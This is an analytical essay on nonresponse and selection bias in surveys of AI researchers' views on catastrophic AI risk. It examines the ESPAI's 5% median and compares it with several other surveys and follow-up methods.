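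According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts first tested the payment on two random groups of 1,003 people from the list, offering one group $50 and the other nothing. Four days later it decided to pay everyone, including the unpaid group. Both versions of the paper report "substantially higher response rates" in the paid group, but neither they nor AI Impacts' page on the survey gives the two rates.

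AI Impacts already has the data to compare the two groups' opinions, which would be even more useful than comparing their response rates. Leverage-salience theory predicts that people who answer for nothing are more interested in the subject than people who answer for $50. If the early unpaid respondents were more worried than the early paid ones, that would be evidence that worry makes people more likely to respond. With 80 unpaid and 120 paid replies, for example, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

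Although the invitation was vague, a curious or well-informed recipient could have worked out what the survey was about. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their emails linked to earlier ESPAI rounds and named some of the team and their affiliations. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages did not feature extinction prominently, and that the 2016 round produced the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes when hardly anyone had heard of the group. In 2023 it also added four venues, which reduced the fraction of people who might have seen the survey before, and the answers about extinction barely changed. Recognition of AI Impacts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. This is weaker evidence against a modest effect, because the median could stay at 5% even with quite a lot of selection.

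In 2022 Grace also tried different senders, sending small batches of invitations with various combinations of logos and affiliations. These included Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Some invitations had no logo. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders, and any differences between affiliations looked like noise. Grace says this was not a careful experiment. She was trying to raise the response rate, so she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and concentrated on whatever seemed to be working. Like the experiments on scientists, the trial measured how many people answered but not how worried they were.

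Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 (15%) answered no questions. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so AI Impacts considers the possible bias small. It probably is, but the worst case is not negligible. On the outcome question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, the share among everyone who opened the survey would be 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. It is very unlikely that all 492 left out of scepticism, since people also close surveys because they are busy.

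About 95% of people who started the 2023 survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw an opinion question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the participants who left or skipped questions were always the least concerned. It also argues that if many people had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, more of the participants who hadn't expected them should have left on seeing them. This is a good argument about people who dislike the questions, but it doesn't address whether worried people were keener to start.

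The 2022 round doesn't have this protection, because 27% of its respondents did not finish.

### Respondents compared with nonrespondents

In two of the rounds, the team looked up public information about people who had not answered. For 2016, Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen nonrespondents. (They report that only 352 people answered, and don't explain the discrepancy.) They describe the differences between the groups as small, but respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for nonrespondents. About 5% of respondents were women, compared with 10% of nonrespondents. All three differences are statistically significant, while the regional differences are not.

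For 2023 the team compared 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents. The preprint reports that people in industry were 61% as likely to respond "as the base rate", women 66%, authors with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. In the journal version, the first two figures instead compare each group's share of respondents with its share of nonrespondents. This makes little difference, since by the new definition industry researchers were about 65% as likely to respond as the average person invited. By either definition, people in industry were much less likely to respond than academics. If they made up 30% of the nonrespondents, for example, about 10% of them answered, compared with 17% of everyone else.

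The effect on the results depends on what each group thinks, and the only evidence on that comes from the members who did answer.

| Group in 2023 | Published figure | Answers from members who responded | Likely effect of their low response on reported worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | Extinction-question median of 5%, the same as academics; slightly higher hopes of good outcomes | None, or slightly up |
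| Women | 66% | Less extreme outcomes expected, both good and bad | Slightly up |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents | Almost none |
| People in Asia | 84% | Extinction-question median of 10%, compared with 5% in Europe and North America | Down |

None of these effects looks large. Women were only about a tenth of the people on the list. Even if the share of women giving 10% or more were 20 percentage points below the share of men, representing women in proportion to their share of the list would lower the overall figure by less than a point.

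AI Impacts uses the last row to argue that an unbiased survey would have found more worry. Two details weaken this argument. The 10% median is for people who took their undergraduate degree in Asia, many of whom now work elsewhere, but the paper reports the 84% figure for "people in Asia". On the outcome question, the Asian-educated respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

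Worry about AI may be more closely tied to experience in the field than to citations. AI Impacts reports that 54% of respondents with at least five years in their current field gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 51% for those with at least ten years and 48% for those with at least twenty. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which is true for citations but less so for years in the field. If experienced researchers were also less likely to answer, as they were in 2016, the results slightly overstate how worried researchers are.

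These comparisons cannot rule out bias from characteristics that were not measured, as Grace and colleagues acknowledged in 2017. Two male academics in the same country, with the same number of citations, can disagree completely about the risk of extinction. If the more worried one is more likely to answer, comparisons by sex, region or employer will not show it.

### Researchers who had barely thought about the subject

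Grace tries to get around this problem in the main argument of the FAQ. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest two of the five options were "very little", for people who couldn't remember thinking about it, and "a little", for people who had talked about it a few times. Respondents who chose these two options had a median answer of 5% on the extinction question, the same as the whole sample.

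Grace reasons that people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. They are also less likely to have recognised the survey or its authors. If their median matches everyone else's, the 5% figure cannot be explained by campaigners rushing to answer.

The reasoning is sound within limits. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%. Grace and colleagues do not report the middle group's median, but if it was also 5% or above, then at least half of every group answered 5% or more, and the same is true of any mixture of the groups. In that case, even a large excess of thoughtful researchers among the respondents would not have raised the overall median to 5% from something lower.

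A second check gives a similar result. Only 10.3% of respondents had thought about the subject "a great deal", which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. If all of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more, removing them would leave the median on the outcome question at 5% and lower the share giving 10% or more from 38% to 31%. This group could therefore have raised that share somewhat, but could not account for most of it.

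However, the 10.3% is an incomplete measure of the respondents' interest. Based on the group sizes Grace and colleagues report, about 41% had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal", and the survey described "a lot" as enough to have views of one's own. Nobody has asked the nonrespondents, so it is unknown whether 41% is high for the field.

Grace's argument also can't rule out selection on opinion among researchers who had thought little about the subject. Some may have given extinction little thought because the idea seems silly to them, and may close the survey when they reach the page that mentions it. Others may feel a vague unease about AI without having thought about it much, and might be slightly more willing to answer a survey about its future. Both effects would make this group look more worried than it is, though neither is likely to be large.

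### Why the median can stay at 5% while the share moves

Selection can change the share of researchers who give 10% or more, which is the figure in many headlines, without changing the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers. On the outcome question, about 42% of respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, about 20% put it at 5% or more but below 10%, and 38% put it at 10% or more. Presumably nearly everyone in the middle group said exactly 5%, so the median is 5% as long as the middle person in the ranking is in that group.

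The next table applies the selection ratio *k* to these figures, assuming that people who would give 10% or more are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else.

| Selection ratio *k* | True share giving 10% or more | True share giving less than 5% | True median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 46% | 36% | 5% |
| 1 | 38% | 42% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| 2 | 23% | 52% | Below 5% |
| 3 | 17% | 56% | Below 5% |

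The median stays at 5% for any *k* between about 0.6 and 1.7, while the true share giving 10% or more falls from 50% to 26% over that range. Two groups with the same median therefore may not be equally worried.

The median is less secure if selection starts at lower estimates. If researchers who would say 5% or more were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as those who would say less, the true median would fall below 5%. The median is safe from the threat that Grace considers, a rush of people with a strong interest in the subject, but not from a mild preference for answering across half the field.

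The median probability that ESPAI respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the share giving it 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

Item nonresponse might explain some or all of that fall. In 2022, 559 of the 738 people who started the survey answered the outcome question. If none of the other 179 would have given 10% or more, the 2022 share would have been 36%, slightly lower than in 2023. That is an extreme assumption, and researchers may really have become less pessimistic, but the comparison between the two years is less reliable than one would expect from the sample sizes.

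### Two published tables that conflict

It would help to know how the share giving 10% or more differs between people who had thought a lot about the subject and those who had not. The preprint and the journal version both include a table on this, but it seems to contain an error.

According to the table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought "a little" or "very little". The next table gives the median for those who had thought more as 5%. These figures cannot both be right, because if 71% of a group gives more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%.

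The 71% figure is also hard to reconcile with the overall result. It would mean that about 790 of the people who had thought more gave over 10%, and the 34% among those who had thought less adds another 211, for a total of about 1,001. But only about 1,022 of the 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more. That leaves 21 of the roughly 970 who had thought about the subject a moderate amount or did not say. A rate of 2% is hard to believe for this middle group when the groups on either side were at 34% and 71%.

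Two figures may have been swapped. In the same table, 41% of those who had thought more gave an *extremely good* outcome a probability above 10%. If the 41% and the 71% were switched, the column would agree with the medians in the other table, and the middle group would come out at about 37%, which is plausible. But the column for people who had thought less doesn't match its medians either. In that column, 68% gave an extremely good outcome a probability above 10%, yet their median in the other table is exactly 10%.

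The anonymised responses are public, so recalculating the table should be easy. Until someone publishes a correction, it is better not to use either the 71% or the 5% median from these tables. The medians of 9% and 5% on the extinction question come from a separate part of the paper and don't conflict with anything else in it.

### Researchers who objected to the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers soon after the preprint came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people on the list, but he declined after reading the questions. He said many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as in previous years, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. He thought almost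 any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

The outcome question makes this assumption and is the only one that respondents could not skip, so someone who rejects the premise has to give numbers anyway or abandon the survey. Dietterich's remark about previous years suggests that he knew roughly what the survey contained, so a vague invitation could do little to stop him from deciding whether to take part based on the survey's subject.

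Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, another researcher in the article, took part and regretted it, because he considered the extinction questions baseless speculation that distracts from more urgent problems. The data therefore include at least one critic's answers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also appears in the article. She did not answer, but only because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the people who do reply are those with less email and those keen to be heard, and so more junior. The comparisons with nonrespondents confirm that respondents were more junior. She also pointed out that the list left out two conferences on AI and ethics, a gap in the sampling frame that would remain even if everyone had answered.

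The article also raises the issue of the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace told the magazine that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that views within AI Impacts are more varied than people think. In the FAQ she adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias to please funders who wanted more bias. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate bias, but the source of the funding may still put sceptics off responding, even if the surveyors don't intend it to.

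The effect of refusals like Dietterich's depends on how common they are. AI Impacts mentions, but doubts, a figure of something like 10% of nonrespondents, based on a handful of people who declined the 2024 round. Suppose this figure is right for 2023, all these refusers would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents. Then the true share putting the chance at 10% or more would be 35% instead of 38%, and the median would still be 5%. Under these assumptions, Grace is right that such refusals have a small effect.

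### Whether a selection ratio of three is plausible

The most direct argument about the size of the bias took place on the EA Forum in January 2024, in the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' post about the results. A commenter called lilly, who had experience running surveys, was not inclined to change their mind about what AI researchers in general believe because of a survey with a 15% response rate. Lilly argued that many researchers do not seem very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had. Lilly suggested inviting a random sample of 4,000 people and offering each $100.

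Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated how much selection bias could have distorted the share of respondents, about 40%, who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, he said, the true share would be about 20%. (The correction formula gives 18%.) He called this a significant revision, but comparable to the survey's other sources of error. He thought a ratio of three was implausibly large, and said that even two would surprise him, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI and few people dropped out after seeing the questions. The largest demographic differences in the survey were ratios of about 1.5, for example between academics and people in industry. He expected selection on opinion to be no stronger than that, so the true share might be 30% or 50% instead of 40%.

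Grace replied to lilly too, saying that she had tried offering $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response rate. Lilly found this hard to believe. Grace also asked where lilly got the view that many researchers are not very concerned, and why it should be less biased than the survey. Lilly cited conversations with two friends who are computer science professors. One of them, who was sympathetic to concerns about AI risk, thought the survey's results didn't match what friends and colleagues said. Lilly still held that nobody could rule out bias when the response rate was 15% and there were good reasons to expect it, and mentioned medical journals that ask for response rates of at least 60%.

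Christiano's argument about a ratio of three is the stronger one. In the 2004 experiments on topic interest, people were told what the survey was about, yet the odds of cooperating were only about 40% higher among those likely to be interested. Researchers who received the ESPAI invitation knew less about what the survey would cover, and interest in AI's future only partly overlaps with worry about it. A ratio of three would require recognition of the sponsor, refusals by sceptics and dropouts during the opening pages all to have large effects in the same direction.

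His own range is closer to an educated guess. Academics probably answer more often than people in industry because of workload and employers' rules, so the difference is weak evidence of how strongly opinion affects answering. A selection ratio of 1.5 in either direction would put the true share of researchers who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance between 29% and 48%. Lilly is therefore right that the survey cannot settle whether a third or a half of AI researchers are this worried, but it does make it hard to maintain that hardly any are. A critic who believes the share is only 5% has to assume a selection ratio of about 12, and nobody in the exchange proposed anything close to that.

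## Other surveys of AI researchers: different groups and different questions

Figures from other surveys of AI researchers look hard to reconcile with the ESPAI's and with each other. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of researchers which one thing worried them most, and only about 3% named existential risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, 77% of whom agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

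Surveys that asked for probabilities also produced different answers. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), the median researcher surveyed in 2019 gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), specialists gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard book talk, where the median answer for extinction or something similar was between 40% and 60%.

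These surveys used different sampling frames and asked different questions, and either difference could account for gaps this large, though critics of a survey tend to blame its response rate.

| Survey | Group invited | Recruitment | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | Email to all 2,652 | 20% | Chance that human-level AI turns out extremely badly | Median 2% |
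| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and a journal | Email, $50 payment | 15% | Chance that high-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly | Median 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | Email to a random 99,516, no payment | 7.6% started, 4.3% analysed | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field, 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, some PhD students and safety researchers | Email to 1,090, some personal contacts | About 10% | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
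| Pew Research Center, 2025 | "AI experts" (1,013 answered) | – | – | AI's effects on society and its regulation | Optimistic, but wanted more regulation |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | Members of the association (475 answered) | – | – | Will scaling up current approaches produce artificial general intelligence? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Specialists in AI risk | Invitations, referrals, self-nomination, professional networks | 20% of the 826 tracked | Chance of catastrophic harm from each of 24 risks in five years | Mean above 10% for 18 risks |
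| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | Audience at a talk on AI and extinction | Code or link shown at the event | About 72% before the talk | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 40–60% |

The figures for the Pew and Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveys come from O'Donovan and colleagues, who summarise both without giving response rates.

### Different answers from the same people

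If the same people give different answers to two questions, nonresponse can't explain the difference. Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements. He found that 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated. But a journalist could use this survey to report either that three-quarters of experts take catastrophic risks seriously or that nearly half think they are overstated.

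The mix of people in the sample mattered less. Field also sent the survey to fellows of an AI safety programme, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Safety researchers were about 9% of respondents. Even if all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, excluding them would lower agreement only from 77% to about 75%. Field also warns that other experts with an interest in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and excluding the safety researchers would not correct for that.

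Two surveys with almost the same response rate show a similar effect. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8% according to O'Donovan and colleagues, whose own survey had a rate of 7.6%. Both teams recruited authors of research papers. O'Donovan's team asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits, 33% saw a rough balance and 9% saw more risks. Bao's team grouped scientists by how high they thought the risks and the benefits were, and put 41% in an "ambivalent" group that saw a lot of both. A scientist who thinks the risks are high and the benefits even higher would be counted as seeing more benefits in O'Donovan's survey and as ambivalent in Bao's.

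Some questions barely measure worry. In the AAAI survey, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly, but someone who considers AI quite safe could easily choose the same answer. AAAI also surveyed its own members, so the results miss everyone who never joined.

### The University College London survey

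O'Donovan's team, at University College London (UCL), had no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals. They found 165,226 people who had written papers posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024. In June 2024 they emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, and later sent two reminders.

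This frame is much broader than the ESPAI's. It includes scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study its effects. A chemist who screens molecules with machine learning may well be on the UCL list but probably isn't on the ESPAI's, and has had less reason to think about superhuman machines. The team also hoped to reach researchers outside universities, many of whom use arXiv, but 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

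The survey lost people at every stage.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Wrote an answer about their greatest worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

This explains why two different response rates are cited. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, using the most generous of AAPOR's six definitions, while Grace gives about 4%, which matches the number of people in the analysis. The fairest comparison with the ESPAI probably counts only people who finished the survey, which gives 5.3% for UCL and 14% for the 2023 ESPAI.

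About 30% of those who started the UCL survey did not finish it, compared with about 5% in the ESPAI. Another 1,058 finished but were left out of the analysis, presumably because they had not ticked "yes" on the consent form. Selection after people had seen the questions could therefore have been greater in the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection, but their paper doesn't compare respondents with nonrespondents.

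The team sorted the written answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, or about 126 people.

Similar fears appear under "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One answer under "safety" was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready". Adding these categories to existential risk gives 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers fall into more than one category. On this broader count, fear of losing control of advanced AI would be about as common as fear of malicious use, though merging categories this way would also require merging malicious use with misuse.

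Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not", but is more careful in the body of the article. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges there that personal judgment shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

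Suppose every researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes human extinction, is certain that it is already spreading false information, and worries most about misinformation. If a survey asked an open question about their greatest worry, no one would name extinction. If it asked for the probability of extinction, the median answer would be 5%.

The open question records only each researcher's greatest worry, so we can infer very little from it about how likely they think any outcome is. The ordering is the same in the ESPAI, which covers several worries. More than half of its 2023 respondents thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern.

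Nonresponse could not plausibly account for the gap between the two surveys. In the 2023 ESPAI, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. For extinction to be the greatest worry of 38% of the UCL list, people with that worry would need to have been about one-seventeenth as likely to answer as everyone else. If they were half as likely to answer, the true share would be 6.6%. The different sampling frames may explain some of the gap, but the different questions are enough to explain nearly all of it.

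The two results still seem odd together, because someone who took a 5% chance of everyone dying seriously might be expected to rank it above fake news. Perhaps many researchers worry most about what is happening now, or about what they think they can influence. Or 5% may be a number people give when a survey asks for one and then don't think about again. The UCL result doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is a good reason not to describe everyone who answers 5% as very worried about extinction.

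Belief in AGI also seems to affect which risks researchers name. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%. The ESPAI's outcome question required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, so its results include probabilities from people who would otherwise have named hype. This assumption can't fully explain the difference between the surveys, because the ESPAI's separate extinction question did not require it and also had a median of 5%.

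### The dispute between the two teams

O'Donovan and colleagues think the ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings. They object that it asks researchers for forecasts as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the series. They also argue that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In their view, such surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity of opinion within the field.

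This criticism is partly right. AI researchers have no proven skill at predicting the long-run effects of AI, so the ESPAI's 5% is poor evidence about the actual danger, though it can still be good evidence about what researchers believe. The complaint about diversity is weaker, because the ESPAI published the full spread of answers, and a respondent who thought the idea absurd could enter zero. The UCL question has its own framing, since it is worded as if respondents are worried and lets them name only one thing.

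Grace criticizes the UCL survey for its response rate, which was much lower than the ESPAI's, although the UCL survey is larger. The UCL team also did not pay respondents, so its survey probably depended more on people with an interest in the subject.

The lower response rate doesn't by itself make the UCL survey more biased. Its results would be skewed if people who care most about misinformation, jobs or bias in AI systems were more willing to answer than people who care most about extinction. That is quite possible, because the survey came from a centre for responsible innovation, and its paper urges policymakers to work on present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks". If sceptics may avoid a survey from AI Impacts, people worried about extinction may avoid one from this team. But in the gun-control experiment, the sponsor's identity had almost no effect on who replied,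 so neither side should rely heavily on this argument.

The UCL team refers readers to Grace's FAQ as "an interesting response" on the methods of both surveys. Putting both questions to the same people in one survey, in random order, would settle the argument more decisively. It would show how many of those who give extinction a 10% chance also name it as their main worry.

### Nearly the same question at the same conferences

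The survey by Zhang and colleagues is the most useful for seeing how much results differ when the sampling frame and question are nearly the same. In 2019 they emailed all 2,652 authors at the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 20% responded. The 2016 and 2022 rounds of the ESPAI used the same two conferences and had similar response rates. All three surveys asked about the same five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability given to "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022.

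Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents about AI that beats the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a lower bar than the ESPAI's definition, which covers every task. They found no significant difference in overall optimism between people who got the two definitions, even though a weaker machine might seem less dangerous.

The drop in the median from 5% to 2% may also exaggerate the change in answers, because answers cluster at round numbers and a small shift in the share giving 5% or more can move the median between them. Only 373 people answered the question in 2019, so chance alone could move that share by about five percentage points, as could a small change in opinion or in who replied.

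The 2019 team looked up 446 randomly chosen nonrespondents and compared them with the people who had answered.

| Trait | Respondents | Nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average h-index (a measure of publications and citations) | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Currently studying for a PhD | 33% | 20% |
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Male | 91% | 89% |

Some people work in both academia and industry, so those rows add up to more than 100%. The team also ran a regression, which estimates the link between each trait and responding to the survey while holding the other traits fixed. Two links remained after a correction for testing many traits at once: respondents had lower h-indexes and were more likely to work in academia. Being a PhD student no longer mattered much, probably because students tend to have low h-indexes.

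Zhang and colleagues reported no "concerning levels of response bias". That is a reasonable description of the traits they measured, although their overall test rejected the hypothesis that respondents and nonrespondents were alike. Junior academics were more likely to respond, as AI Impacts also found in its own rounds. If junior academics think differently about the risk, all of these surveys may be biased in the same direction, and comparing their results would not reveal it.

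The same project provides rare evidence about nonrespondents' opinions. The team wrote again to the 352 people who had answered the ESPAI in 2016, and could match 49 usable replies to the earlier answers. In 2016, those 49 had collectively put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2062, compared with 2058 for the full sample, so the people who replied again had held fairly typical views about timing. This is only mildly reassuring, because 49 is a small group, the forecast is about timing instead of danger, and everyone had already answered one survey. But the 2016 data also include answers about extremely bad outcomes, so someone could run the same check on how worried people were about those.

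### Groups selected for their interest in risk

Saeri and colleagues wanted specialists, so they defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three.

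The team recruited from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, from participants' nominations of colleagues, through a public self-nomination form, and through professional networks. It could track invitations only for the database and the nominated colleagues, and 163 of those 826 people (20%) took part. The other 109 participants, 40% of the panel, came through the public form and professional networks, where the number of people invited is unknown, so the whole panel has no response rate.

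Saeri and colleagues say that self-nominated experts may be more concerned about AI than experts in general. Participants also rated only the risks they knew about, and people may be especially worried about their own speciality. Even if everyone on a list of AI risk specialists responded, we would learn little about what the average machine learning researcher thinks, because the list doesn't cover machine learning researchers in general.

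The study also counts events much less severe than extinction as a "catastrophe", including those that cause more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. During pilot testing, the team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cause more damage than that each year. The highest estimate, 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, is a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the ESPAI's usual headline figure is a median. The 21.5% and 5% figures involve different events, time limits, averages and people, and nonresponse explains little of the gap between them.

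The Harvard event is an example of strong self-selection. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 129 of them answered a questionnaire. This response rate of about 72% is the highest in the table, although the group is the least representative. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who responded both before and after the talk. These respondents' mean estimate before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% on the ESPAI question that the organisers adapted. Their median rose from the 40–60% band before the talk to the 60–80% band after it.

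The question's wording and answer options probably contributed to the high starting point. In the Harvard survey, respondents had to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" and choose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank box. The middle range was 40–60%, an obvious choice for anyone unsure, and five of the seven were above 20%.

A second question gives a cleaner comparison because other polls used the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of American voters in 2023. If the undergraduates were typical of the people who could have come, supporters would need to have been about 20 times as likely as everyone else to attend and answer. They weren't typical, since only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and opinion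 may have shifted in two years. Still, a book talk with an alarming title can produce a selection ratio far larger than those at issue in the argument over the ESPAI, which are between 1 and 3.

Polls of AI safety leaders select for concern about AI risk, since people are prominent in that community partly because they consider the risk serious. One such poll in 2026 published answers from only the 59 respondents who had agreed to make theirs public. It can describe what prominent people in that community think.

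People who sign a public statement are also self-selected. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatures, which include those of senior people such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are strong evidence that some employees of those companies are concerned. But an employee who didn't sign may disagree, fear the consequences of signing, or never have seen the statement.

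### Inviting researchers after September 2026

Nearly all these opinions are old by the standards of the field. Tech Brew pointed out that the UCL survey took place before reasoning models arrived, and the Delphi study ended in November 2025. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Without the survey's sampling frame and response rate, that figure can't be compared with the others. "Slowing or stopping" also combines two different policies, so a researcher who wants a few more months of testing counts the same as one who wants a permanent ban.

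Survey invitations are also harder to write now that AI risk is so widely discussed. In September, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* described how a series of incidents and warnings had pushed self-improving AI to the centre of public debate. The same month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a senior OpenAI employee who considered a genuine loss of control "entirely possible". By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

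In 2023, the ESPAI could describe its subject as "the future of AI progress" without most people knowing that it would ask about risk. A researcher who reads that phrase in late 2026 will probably think of the danger immediately. In terms of leverage-salience theory, the news has already made the risk salient, and a vague invitation can't change that. Worried researchers may be more eager to reply than they were in 2023, and so may colleagues who are tired of the alarm. Employees of AI companies may be more hesitant to reply.

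The effect could also go the other way. If nearly every AI researcher now has a view on the risk, respondents and nonrespondents may differ less in their interest in the subject than they did when it was a niche concern. No published experiment has tested either possibility on AI researchers since September.

This will make the next results difficult to interpret. If a new survey finds much more worry than the ESPAI did in 2023, researchers may have changed their minds, or a different part of the field may have answered. Reusing the 2023 invitation would not remove the ambiguity, because researchers would now read the same words differently. Surveyors could now use the list of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* to check how many signatories are in their sampling frame and whether those signatories reply more often than colleagues at the same companies.

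## Follow-up studies of people who did not answer

Surveyors can learn about people who did not answer a survey by contacting some of them again or by studying a proxy for their opinions. The table lists the four main methods, from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive follow-up of a random subsample | Opinions of some nonrespondents | Nearly everyone in the subsample answers |
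| Short form with a single question | One opinion of some nonrespondents | People who answer it resemble those who still refuse, and the question gets the same answers alone as in the full survey |
| Late respondents as stand-ins | Opinions of people who needed reminders | Nonrespondents resemble them |
| Public records | Traits such as sex, employer and publications | Among people with the same traits, opinion does not affect answering |

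### Double sampling

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed drawing a second random sample from the people who had not answered the first request, and then working hard to get a reply from all of them. This is called double sampling. Chance alone decides who is in the second sample, so if everyone in it answers, its average is an unbiased estimate for all the nonrespondents. The surveyors then combine the two averages:

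estimate = (response rate × respondent mean) + (nonresponse rate × follow-up mean)

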